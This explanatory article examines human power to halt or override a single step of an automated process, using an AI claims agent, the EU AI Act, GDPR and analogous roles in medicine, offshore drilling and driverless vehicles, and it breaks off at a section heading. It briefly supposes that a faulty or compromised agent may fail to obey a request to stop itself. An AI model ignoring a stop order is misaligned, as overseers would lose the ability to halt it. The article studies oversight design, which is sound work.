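# Human authority to halt or override a single step in an automated process

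## Stopping one step and overseeing a whole system

Human authority over a single step is a particular person's power to stop, refuse or replace one action in an automated process while the rest continues. A bank clerk exercises it by holding back one suspicious transfer, and a pharmacist by declining to dispense one computer-generated prescription. It differs from the power to change, suspend or withdraw the whole system, which affects every case the system handles. Writers on AI tend to call both "human oversight". *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives a typical definition, in which at least one person monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. That definition covers both someone who blocks a single payment and someone who reads monthly error rates and takes the software out of service.

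The difference matters more in practice with AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human instruction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents can take wrong actions with serious or irreversible consequences, and that nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance. Testing before release therefore cannot cover every case, so someone has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

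### An AI agent that handles insurance claims

Suppose an insurer gives its claims work to an AI agent. For each claim, the agent reads the form and attached documents, checks the policy, scores the fraud risk, sets an amount, sends the customer a decision and pays. The insurer has named a claims officer as the reviewer, who can stop or change what the agent does on a particular claim. The officer also has standing, a recognised right to stop a step on their own judgement, which may come from law, a licence, the employer's rules or a permission in the software.

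Insurers already run processes like this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for small claims (under AUD 500) for food that spoils in a power cut. Of its seven agents, one plans the work, one handles data security, and the others check the cover, match the claim against weather records, look for fraud, calculate the payout and write an audit summary. A claims professional receives the summary within five minutes of the customer filing the claim and decides on the payment. Allianz automates more of the process in its German pet insurance, where software alone processed 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Human experts take the cases in which the system's result is uncertain.

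A step is one action or decision that has its own effect and that someone could withhold without ending the process. Paying a claim is a step because money leaves the insurer's account, and the agent can still process every other claim if the officer withholds the payment. Sending the decision is also a step, because a customer who reads a refusal may give up or borrow money for the repair. Whether fraud scoring is a step depends on how the score is used. If a high score by itself sends the file to investigators, the scoring has its own effect and counts as a step. If the score only feeds into a later decision, scoring is part of that decision, and the officer can deal with it by stopping the decision.

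Halting a step means preventing it from starting or stopping it before it is complete, as when the officer blocks a payment of £485 that is still in the queue. Overriding a step means replacing the system's output for that step with the reviewer's own decision, so that £520 goes out instead. Reversing a step means undoing it after it has taken effect. Once the £485 has arrived, the officer can no longer halt the payment, and the insurer has to send a top-up and a corrected letter, or ask for money back if it paid too much. Some effects cannot be reversed, such as when a customer has scrapped a repairable car because of a wrong letter.

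An insurer can let the officer halt a payment in two ways. With an approval gate, the process waits until a person consents. With an interrupt, the process continues unless a person stops it. Suppose the agent queues a payment at noon and the officer is away until three. A gate holds the payment until the officer returns, but an interrupt with a two-hour window lets it go out at two. The insurer could truthfully describe both designs as giving a person control over payments, although the officer's inaction blocks the payment only in the first.

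### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Engineers and lawyers usually express this difference with the labels "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two roles in causal terms. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux also note that a much-cited scale of automation treats the change from one role to the other as just one more increment of machine authority. At level five of the scale, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto the action.

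People use both labels loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace "in the loop" to at least three origins: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses serve as training data. A worker who labels training examples is in the loop in this last sense but may never stop anything. People also apply the label to software that only advises. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes "AI-in-the-loop" for such systems, because the person remains the main decision-maker and the machine supplies analysis. Allianz uses "human in the loop" in two senses. In its account of Project Nemo, a human in the loop makes each payment decision. In its principles for responsible AI, human-in-the-loop oversight means that designated people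 monitor the AI's use and can intervene, which in Baum and Laux's terms is a human on the loop.

"On the loop" has a different weakness, and a worse one for this subject, because it covers both authority over a single step and system-level oversight, which means monitoring, changing, suspending or withdrawing the whole system. Baum and Laux find that the label covers three timings. Someone may watch in real time and intervene at once, review logs daily or weekly and adjust the system afterwards, or set limits in advance on what the system may do. Only a person who can act before an output takes effect can change that particular decision. People who review logs or set limits act on the process that produces decisions. Some publications, such as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), use a further label, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.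 The UK's Mills Review of AI in financial services distinguishes five human roles. In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) conclude that inconsistent use of such terms leaves people unsure what kind of oversight is intended.

Anyone using the labels has to say which process they describe, because one person can fit all three. The claims officer might have to approve every payment above £1,000, have an hour to stop smaller ones, and have no influence over the fraud score. That officer is in the loop for large payments, on the loop for smaller ones and outside it for the fraud score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that a person cannot approve each action of an agent that works through a long task. That is true, but a person can still approve a chosen step, as in Project Nemo, where a person approves one step at the end of a long chain of automated ones.

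### How the two powers differ

Authority over one step and system-level oversight differ in what a person acts on, when, on what evidence, at what cost and by whose power. For the claims agent the differences look like this:

| | Authority over one step | System-level oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What the person acts on | One payment, refusal or letter | The agent's instructions, limits and version, or its permission to run |
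| When | Before the step takes effect or while it is under way | Usually after many claims, with effect on later ones |
| Evidence | The claim file and the agent's output for it | Averages, error rates, complaints, comparisons between groups of customers |
| Cost of one use | The officer's time and one customer's wait | A wait for every customer, or a return to manual work |
| Who holds the power | The named claims officer | The insurer's management, and in some cases a regulator |

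Delay alone does not turn the power to stop one step into oversight of a whole system. If the insurer releases payments only after an officer has gone through the day's batch at five o'clock, some decisions will be eight hours old by then, but the officer can still stop any of them. Baum and Laux also draw the line at whether the person can intervene before the individual output takes effect. According to the EDPS, oversight can matter most during this period, because a person can still prevent the harm.

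People use a power more readily when a mistake would do less harm. If the officer halts a correct payment (a false stop), one customer waits a day. If a manager suspends the agent over a groundless suspicion, a thousand customers wait, or the insurer has to find staff to do the agent's work. A manager will reasonably want much stronger evidence than the officer needs, and the agent will have paid many more claims by the time that evidence exists.

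Different people also tend to hold the two powers. Under the EU AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that uses it, must suspend its use on finding reason to think that it may present a risk within the Act's meaning. An officer who has no share in that power but notices the same fault in many files can keep stopping individual payments and tell a superior, but cannot make the agent stop producing the fault. Baum and Laux suggest spreading oversight over several layers because a front-line operator who is part of the process may lack critical distance from it, and a separate person who reviews aggregate patterns can supply some. Allianz's Australian system has something of both layers. It sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, and management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual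 claim outcomes to reveal deviations early.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers both powers. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed and put them on the market, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The fourth paragraph, in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. Under point (d), they must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state, a condition in which it can rest without causing further harm.

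If the Act applied to the claims agent, point (d) would cover an officer who sees £485 on the screen and enters £520. It would also cover an officer who takes a bereaved customer's file away from the agent and handles it by hand from the start, which is somewhat broader than stopping one step. Point (e) would cover the button that stops the agent for everybody. The Act's verbs "interrupt" and "reverse" can mislead. In point (e), "interrupt" means interrupting the system, whereas interrupting a single payment leaves the agent running and belongs under point (d). An officer can easily "reverse" an output before payment, but after payment the insurer needs a further procedure to recover the money.

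Point (d) does not require an approval gate. A provider could satisfy it with an interrupt, as long as the person can actually use it in the situation at hand. Article 14(5) is stricter and does require an approval gate for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. Much of the use is probably in those fields.

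Under the remaining points of Article 14(4), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Monitoring under point (a) comes closest to a duty to look at results across many cases, but the Article does not prescribe totals, averages or any other method. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give overseers the authority they need to act.

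None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly from that date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

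Article 14 would probably not apply to the claims agent even then. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, explains that the high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as excluding systems used only for claims management. According to another law firm, Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also mean that an insurer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement does not change the system's intended purpose.

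### A thousand claims a day

Suppose the agent settles 1,000 claims a day and a fair settlement averages £500, so it should pay out about £500,000 daily. Two faults can then harm an individual customer's trust about equally but look completely different to the people in charge of the agent.

In the first case, ten of the thousand settlements are wrong by £200 each, for different reasons. The agent has counted an invoice twice, skipped a page, or applied the excess from an old policy. An officer who opens one of these files has a good chance of seeing the error because the file contains the evidence, such as invoices that don't add up to the sum the agent used. The daily total barely shows these errors. If six customers receive too much and four too little, the net error is £400, or 0.08% of the day's payments.

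In the other case the agent underpays every claim by 3%. It may deduct for wear that the price guide has already taken into account, so a customer who should get £500 gets £485. The officer finds in the file the right policy, the right invoices and an amount a sensible human assessor might have chosen. If fair amounts for similar damage vary around an independent guide price with a standard deviation of 10%, a 3% shift is less than a third of that standard deviation, and nobody can detect it from a single claim.

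Averages behave differently, because individual variation cancels as the number of claims grows. The standard error of an average over *n* claims, which measures how far the average strays by chance, is 10% divided by the square root of *n*:

- for 1 claim it is 10%, and a 3% shortfall disappears in it;
- for 100 claims it is 1%, and the shortfall is three times as large;
- for 1,000 claims it is about 0.32%, and the shortfall is more than nine times as large.

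Someone who compares the average with the guide can therefore find the fault from one day's payments. If nobody does, customers lose £15,000 a day, or about £5.5 million a year.

An officer who reads 50 files at random has about a 40% chance of coming across at least one of the ten isolated errors. With the 3% underpayment, all 50 files contain the fault, and the officer will probably pass every one. More diligence would not have prevented these misses. Reading all 1,000 files would not help either, unless the officer also kept a tally against the guide, which is system-level monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that AI systems err at rates and in patterns that a review of outputs does not detect.

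Totals can also miss faults. If the insurer compares this month's average with last month's, and the agent has underpaid since the day it started, the comparison will show no change. Totals can also hide a fault that affects only one group of claims. If the agent underpays only the 50 daily claims from one region, by 10%, the shortfall is £2,500, or half a per cent of the day's payments. That is less than twice the standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Within the region, the same shortfall is about seven times the standard error, but the insurer will see this only if somebody thinks to divide the figures by region. A fault confined to a group that nobody has thought to check can last a long time.

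UK motor insurance provides a real case that arose without an AI agent. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, surveyed 12 firms with about 70% of the market for its *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024). It compared their settlements for stolen and written-off cars with trade guide prices, but examined no individual cases. Some firms' average settlements were below the available guide prices, which the FCA took as a sign that they had treated some customers unfairly. It also found standard deductions that took little account of the particular car. Most of the firms took 20% off the value of any vehicle that an insurer had written off before, whatever the type of damage. Such a deduction looks like the correct application of a rule when seen in a single file.

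Several of the firms had not been checking the figures that would have revealed the problem. Some did not monitor the average gap between their valuations and the guide prices. One, which outsourced part of the work on most of these claims, relied on an annual audit of a small sample. Others monitored complaints, which are a poor substitute. Some firms opened with a low offer and raised it for customers who objected, and those who accepted the low offer did not appear in the complaints data.

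A capable reviewer can catch an error that contradicts something in the file before any money is paid, but not a small error repeated in every file or an unfair pattern that appears only when groups of customers are compared. System-level oversight can find both, given an independent benchmark and figures broken down by the right groups, but it misses isolated errors that cancel out and tends to find harm to individuals late. It also doesn't show who was harmed. The FCA expects about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million for past underpayments, roughly £740 each, but averages could not identify them. Direct Line Group had to review five years of claims outcomes to work out what it owed and to whom.

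## The authority a reviewer needs

A claims officer who notices that the agent has counted an invoice twice can prevent the overpayment only if she has the authority to stop the payment. Even if the insurer writes that authority into her job description, it is useless when the payment screen has no hold button, or when a team leader has to agree first and is unavailable. The authority a reviewer needs has five parts: a named designation, power to act without a superior's consent, a technical permission that matches the formal right, protection from retaliation, and a rule on who may lift the stop.

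### The parts of standing

Designating a reviewer makes one person responsible for stopping a bad step. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation has to deliberately assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. When they applied their framework to a hiring process, they found a risk of diffused responsibility between two formally designated overseers. If the insurer names "the claims team" as the reviewer, a dozen people may see the double-counted invoice and each assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The insurer also needs a named deputy, because otherwise no one can use a two-hour interrupt window while the officer is on holiday.

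An officer who needs a superior's consent to hold a payment can only suggest a hold, and the payment may go out before the superior decides. An insurer can grant the power to halt fairly freely, because a mistaken halt delays one customer's payment by a day. It has more reason to limit the power to override, since an officer who can replace £485 with £48,500 can do serious damage. The insurer might sensibly let the officer halt any payment alone but require a second signature for a replacement amount above £1,000.

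The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026 calls for a documented tie-breaker when overseers disagree with each other or when one of them disagrees with a high-confidence output from the system. Senior management has the last word where necessary. The officer keeps the power to halt the payment only if it stays on hold while the managers confer. If it goes out unless they back the officer in time, only the managers can halt it.

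The formal right also has to work in the software. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for interventions that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The claims officer would have a pseudo-option if the screen let them mark a claim "on hold" while the payment service worked from a separate list and paid it anyway. Software can also give someone a power that nobody intended, for example if the rules let a trainee approve £1,000 but the software accepts £50,000.

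In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for the technical part of standing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, like any powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He wants an authorised person to always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task, and he wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. This matters for the claims officer because a faulty or compromised agent may fail to carry out a request to stop itself. Pausing the agent halfway through a claim affects more than one payment, since it also delays the letter, the remaining work on that claim, and any other claims the same running agent handles. A company that installs such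 a brake still has to decide who is authorised to use it and whether that person may do so without asking.

Retaliation can take the form of lost pay as well as dismissal. Suppose the officer halts 40 payments in a week and 35 of those payments turn out to be correct. If the insurer pays bonuses for claims closed per hour, the officer loses money even if nobody decided to punish them. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the things that undermine oversight.

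The EDPS checklist asks for a formal mechanism that protects operators from reprisals, but only when they pause the entire system because they suspect a systemic problem. For a single decision, it asks organisations to state in the operator's task description that an override is possible, make the override button easy to reach, and record and analyse every override. It also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator. These records can reveal faults in the agent, but a manager could also use them to rank officers by how often they hold up the process. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind insurers. An insurer that adopts it would do well to also protect officers who stop a single decision, since they do this far more often than they pause the whole system.

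Finally, someone has to be able to lift a stop, or a mistaken one would leave a customer unpaid forever. But if anybody can lift it, a colleague whose bonus depends on the day's total could reverse the officer's decision within minutes. The insurer can restrict this power to the officer, a more senior person or someone outside the claims department, and can require a written reason.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

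An employer can grant all of this and still end up with a reviewer who stops nothing. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the premise that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The officer's hold keeps the money in the account.
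- Epistemic access: the person has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation. The officer can tell that the total includes an invoice twice, and knows what a hold will do.
- Self-control: the person can decide for any course of action open to them and follow through. An officer who has not slept, or whose attention has drifted after hours of faultless claims, may lack it.
- Fitting intentions: the person's intentions suit the role. The officer wants to prevent wrong payments, with due regard for customers who are waiting for correct ones.

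Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions together, and they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an officer whose hold button does nothing is neither effective nor morally responsible for the payment that goes out. They warn against applying this definition in law, where responsibility has other meanings.

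The last condition is there because a capable and well-informed overseer can still do the job badly, either on purpose or from lack of interest. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. An overseer may also have two duties that conflict. A personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking may have to invite people who look weaker on paper. The claims officer has a similar conflict if the insurer also expects them to clear the queue by five o'clock.

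Requiring reviewers to give reasons can help or harm oversight. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who have to justify their conduct will pay more attention. But overseers who must file a report after each override, and who doubt that they could explain one convincingly, may let a bad output stand. An insurer could reduce this effect by requiring as much written explanation for letting a flagged payment through as for stopping it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of job design, suggests that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions but may make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

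Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the words "sufficient" and "fitting" open. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and say that the level required depends on the context, but they do not try to set it. Under their definition, an officer whose button does not work clearly has no causal power, but it is unclear whether an officer who may hold payments only up to £1,000 has enough.

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and split the ability to intervene in two. "Oversight capability" concerns the person and includes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. "Intervention feasibility" concerns the circumstances, such as how often someone has to intervene, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent it is and what harm a wrong intervention could do. The distinction is useful for the claims agent because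 an officer with every permission can easily hold five payments a day but could not properly deal with 300, even with more authority.

The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. The real-time layer corresponds roughly to authority over one step, and the systemic layer to system-level oversight. In a separate compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who meets a problem beyond their own power can signal people in another layer to act.

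Neither framework is a tested method. Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions by argument. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found gaps in who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether overseers who satisfy the template stop more bad outputs.

### Three established roles

Laws in other fields already specify who may stop a step and who may restart it. In the EU, a Qualified Person certifies each batch of medicine before sale. On US offshore oil and gas platforms, workers have stop-work authority. In Germany, a technical supervisor monitors driverless vehicles remotely.

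| | Qualified Person | Stop-work authority | Technical supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | An expert with set qualifications in the manufacturer's service | All personnel | A natural person with technical means to deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres |
| What triggers it | Every batch, suspicious or not | Imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | A request or warning from the vehicle, though the supervisor can deactivate it at any time |
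| Who can undo a stop | Only a Qualified Person can certify the batch | The individual with ultimate work authority | The supervisor releases the manoeuvre with which a waiting vehicle continues |
| What protects the holder | No clause against reprisals, but the company cannot sell without a certificate | A right to act "without fear of reprisal" | No clause against reprisals, but compulsory liability insurance |

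The Qualified Person operates an approval gate. Under Article 48 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a medicines manufacturer must always have at least one such person available. The candidate needs a degree in a field such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry and normally two years' practical experience with authorised manufacturers, according to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex. Article 51 makes this person responsible for ensuring that the company has made and checked each batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch in a register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years.

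The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, requires a batch to stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site until the Qualified Person certifies it. The company must have safeguards against early release, either physical, such as separate storage and labels, or electronic, such as validated computer systems. If the Qualified Person does nothing, the medicine does not reach patients. The Qualified Person's formal right and technical permission match, unlike those of the claims officer whose "on hold" label has no effect.

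Annex 16 makes the Qualified Person responsible for 21 matters, from supplier audits to test results, but the person may delegate the work to trained staff or outside parties. Annex 16 also allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch despite an unexpected event during manufacture, if the batch meets its registered specifications and an investigation finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy.

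No manager can sign in the Qualified Person's place, although neither Article 51 nor Annex 16 stops a company from taking a rejected batch to another of its Qualified Persons. Articles 48 to 52 do not protect a Qualified Person from dismissal or other reprisals, though national employment law may offer some protection. Article 52 lets member states suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin for failing to meet the role's obligations. The risk of suspension gives the Qualified Person a personal reason to refuse a doubtful batch, and the manufacturer cannot avoid a refusal by leaving the post empty.

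The EU is replacing this law. A new directive, (EU) 2026/2649, enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions of the reform will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

The US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), introduced a very different arrangement with *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Stop-work authority is an interrupt, since drilling continues unless somebody objects. Section 250.1930 in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, requires operators to give all personnel both the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, or to decline a task. Anyone notified to stop must comply immediately, so a cook who sees a frayed cable under load does not have to convince the crane operator first.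 The person in charge of the work must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

Under section 250.1931 of the regulation, the operator must identify one individual with ultimate work authority, and everyone must know who that is at all times. If several facilities work together, one person has this authority over all of them. That individual decides when the danger is over and work may resume, and the decision must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable. Neither section requires a written justification for the stop itself. Stopping work is therefore easier than restarting it, unlike in an office where a reviewer must write a report to override a step but can approve it with one click.

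The promise that workers can act without fear of reprisal is also limited. The regulation requires the company to include it in its procedures, and BSEE can penalise a company whose safety programme does not comply, but sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 do not themselves give a punished worker a remedy. The trigger is narrow as well. Most people on a platform can recognise danger to life, whereas spotting a wrong deduction in a claim takes some expertise. An insurer that copied the model would have to choose a trigger its staff can recognise, such as a payment to a bank account that does not belong to the customer.

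Germany's technical supervisor for driverless vehicles comes closest to a person who works with an AI agent. In 2021 the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, proposed moving driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation in defined areas. The resulting act added sections 1d to 1f to the Road Traffic Act (StVG). Section 1d defines the supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve its driving manoeuvres. Section 1e requires that the vehicle can drive without the supervisor's constant attention.

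Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data to judge the situation. Under section 1f, the supervisor must assess the proposal and release it if the data permit a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. In either case, the law provides for a safe state, which section 1d(4), in the wording a Bundestag committee recommended, describes as the vehicle stopping at the safest possible place, on its own initiative or the supervisor's.

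Under Section 1e, the supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the vehicle at any time. But if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and go into the safe state. The machine can therefore block a human's instruction to proceed, but not an instruction to stop. The same rule would suit the claims agent. The software could reject an officer's figure of £48,500 for exceeding the policy limit, but it could not release a payment that the officer has held.

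A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service discusses the supervisor as a new party that can be held liable. The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that operates it, must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks and must take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor. But Sections 1d to 1f do not protect the supervisor from an employer who thinks the fleet stands still too often.

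### The law on automated decisions

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This duty complements those that Article 14 places on providers. Sterz and colleagues read Article 26(2) as requiring epistemic access and causal power, and find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions.

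The Article does not define "authority". A deployer could argue that an officer who needs a team leader's consent to hold a payment has enough authority, but a court might disagree. The Article also does not protect the officer from reprisals. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements, but halting a payment is not in itself a report.

Data protection law matters more for the claims agent, because it already applies and does not depend on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay an insurance claim can easily have such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national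 law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Much therefore depends on how much human involvement keeps a decision from resting "solely" on automation. Article 22 does not specify this, but the EU's data protection authorities addressed it in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. Under this test, an insurer still makes solely automated decisions if the officer who is shown every refusal has no permission to alter one, or has permission but approves everything unread.

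The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to earlier stages of a process in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied information. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the bank might not be able to give one and the agency would not have to.

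The judgment is relevant to the claims agent's fraud score, particularly if an outside company supplies it. An officer may have full authority over the refusal but still refuse nearly every claim with a score above 80. The scoring could then count as the decision, and a person with authority over only the last step would intervene too late. The insurer would have to give someone the power to question or replace the score. The judgment does not make clear how strongly a human must rely on a score before the rule applies.

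The UK has since rewritten its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which inserts Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs people, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. It keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health records.

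The UK wording omits the phrase "authority and competence", but a person's involvement could hardly be called meaningful if they could not change the result. The involvement must also occur "in the taking of the decision". An officer who carefully reads a sample of last week's settlements would probably not meet that condition.

### Job-seeker profiling in Poland

Poland's employment offices are one of the few cases in which somebody counted how often officials used a formal power to override. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their registration data and interview answers. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. An adviser could change the profile the software assigned.

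*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, found that advisers changed the profile assigned by the software in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. The reasons that emerged for so few changes were a lack of time to examine the details of a case, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. The advisers had causal power in the sense of Sterz and colleagues, since changing a profile changed the help on offer. Their fear of supervisors suggests that they lacked protection from retaliation, which a clearer override button would not have provided.

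The rate alone does not prove that the advisers let many bad profiles through. If the software had been right 99.5% of the time, they might have corrected nearly every error. The claims agent makes a thousand settlements a day, ten of them wrong. At the same rate, a reviewer would override about six, and these could all be good corrections or all be false stops. A high rate would not have been reassuring either, because the EDPS regards a need for frequent human intervention as a sign of deficient design. It advises against deploying such a system until its operators have dealt with the risks.

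The Polish advisers' own explanations are stronger evidence than the percentage, because the advisers gave reasons for accepting results that were unrelated to whether the results were right. The offices could have measured how often advisers missed errors by having a second adviser assess a sample of job-seekers without seeing the software's profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme's legal basis in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, set out which data the offices could use. The government ended the profiling in 2019.

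## The information and time a reviewer needs

Lack of time was one reason Poland's employment advisers rarely changed the software's profiles. A claims officer with a working hold button also can't use it well if the screen shows only a claim number and an amount, or if two hundred other payments are waiting. Sterz and colleagues include knowledge of the situation among their four conditions for effective oversight, and acquiring that knowledge takes time.

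### What to know about one step

Before deciding on a step, a reviewer needs to know:

- what the step will do in the world, such as who will receive money or a refusal, and when;
- whether anyone can undo it afterwards, and at what cost;
- what it rests on, meaning the documents, rules and earlier results behind it;
- how sure the system is, and of what;
- what the process has already done in the same case;
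- what stopping the step will cause, for this customer and for the rest of the process.

Suppose a customer claims for a car repair with two invoices, one for £430 and one for £210, and the policy has an excess of £100. The insurer owes £540. But the customer has sent the smaller invoice twice, as a photo and as a PDF, and the agent has counted both copies and queued a payment of £750. The officer could see this payment on either of two screens:

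| | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Execute settlement, claim 20417" | Sends £750 to the customer's bank account at 14:00, followed by the decision letter |
| Undoing it | Nothing | No recall after 14:00; the insurer would have to ask the customer for the money |
| Basis | "Documents verified" | £430 (invoice 2051, page 2) + £210 (invoice 118, page 3) + £210 (invoice 118, page 5) – £100 excess, each linked to its page |
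| Certainty | "Confidence 97%" | Cover: 97%. Amount: no estimate |
| Done so far | Nothing | Fraud check passed; no earlier payment; no letter sent |
| Effect of stopping | Buttons marked "Approve" and "Reject" | "Hold" delays this payment and letter; the customer hears of a delay tomorrow; other claims continue |

Everything on the poor screen is true, but the officer would have to open the file and add up the invoices to find the error. The good screen shows the error in one line, where invoice 118 appears twice.

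The confidence figure on the poor screen is the most misleading item. A score of 97% is useful if about 97 of every 100 outputs with that score are right, and if the officer knows which output it describes. Here the score applies to the agent's correct finding that the policy covers the repair. The sum is wrong, and the agent gave no confidence estimate for it. The label "Reject" can also do harm, because an officer who thinks it sends the customer a refusal will hesitate to press it over a doubt about £210.

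### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

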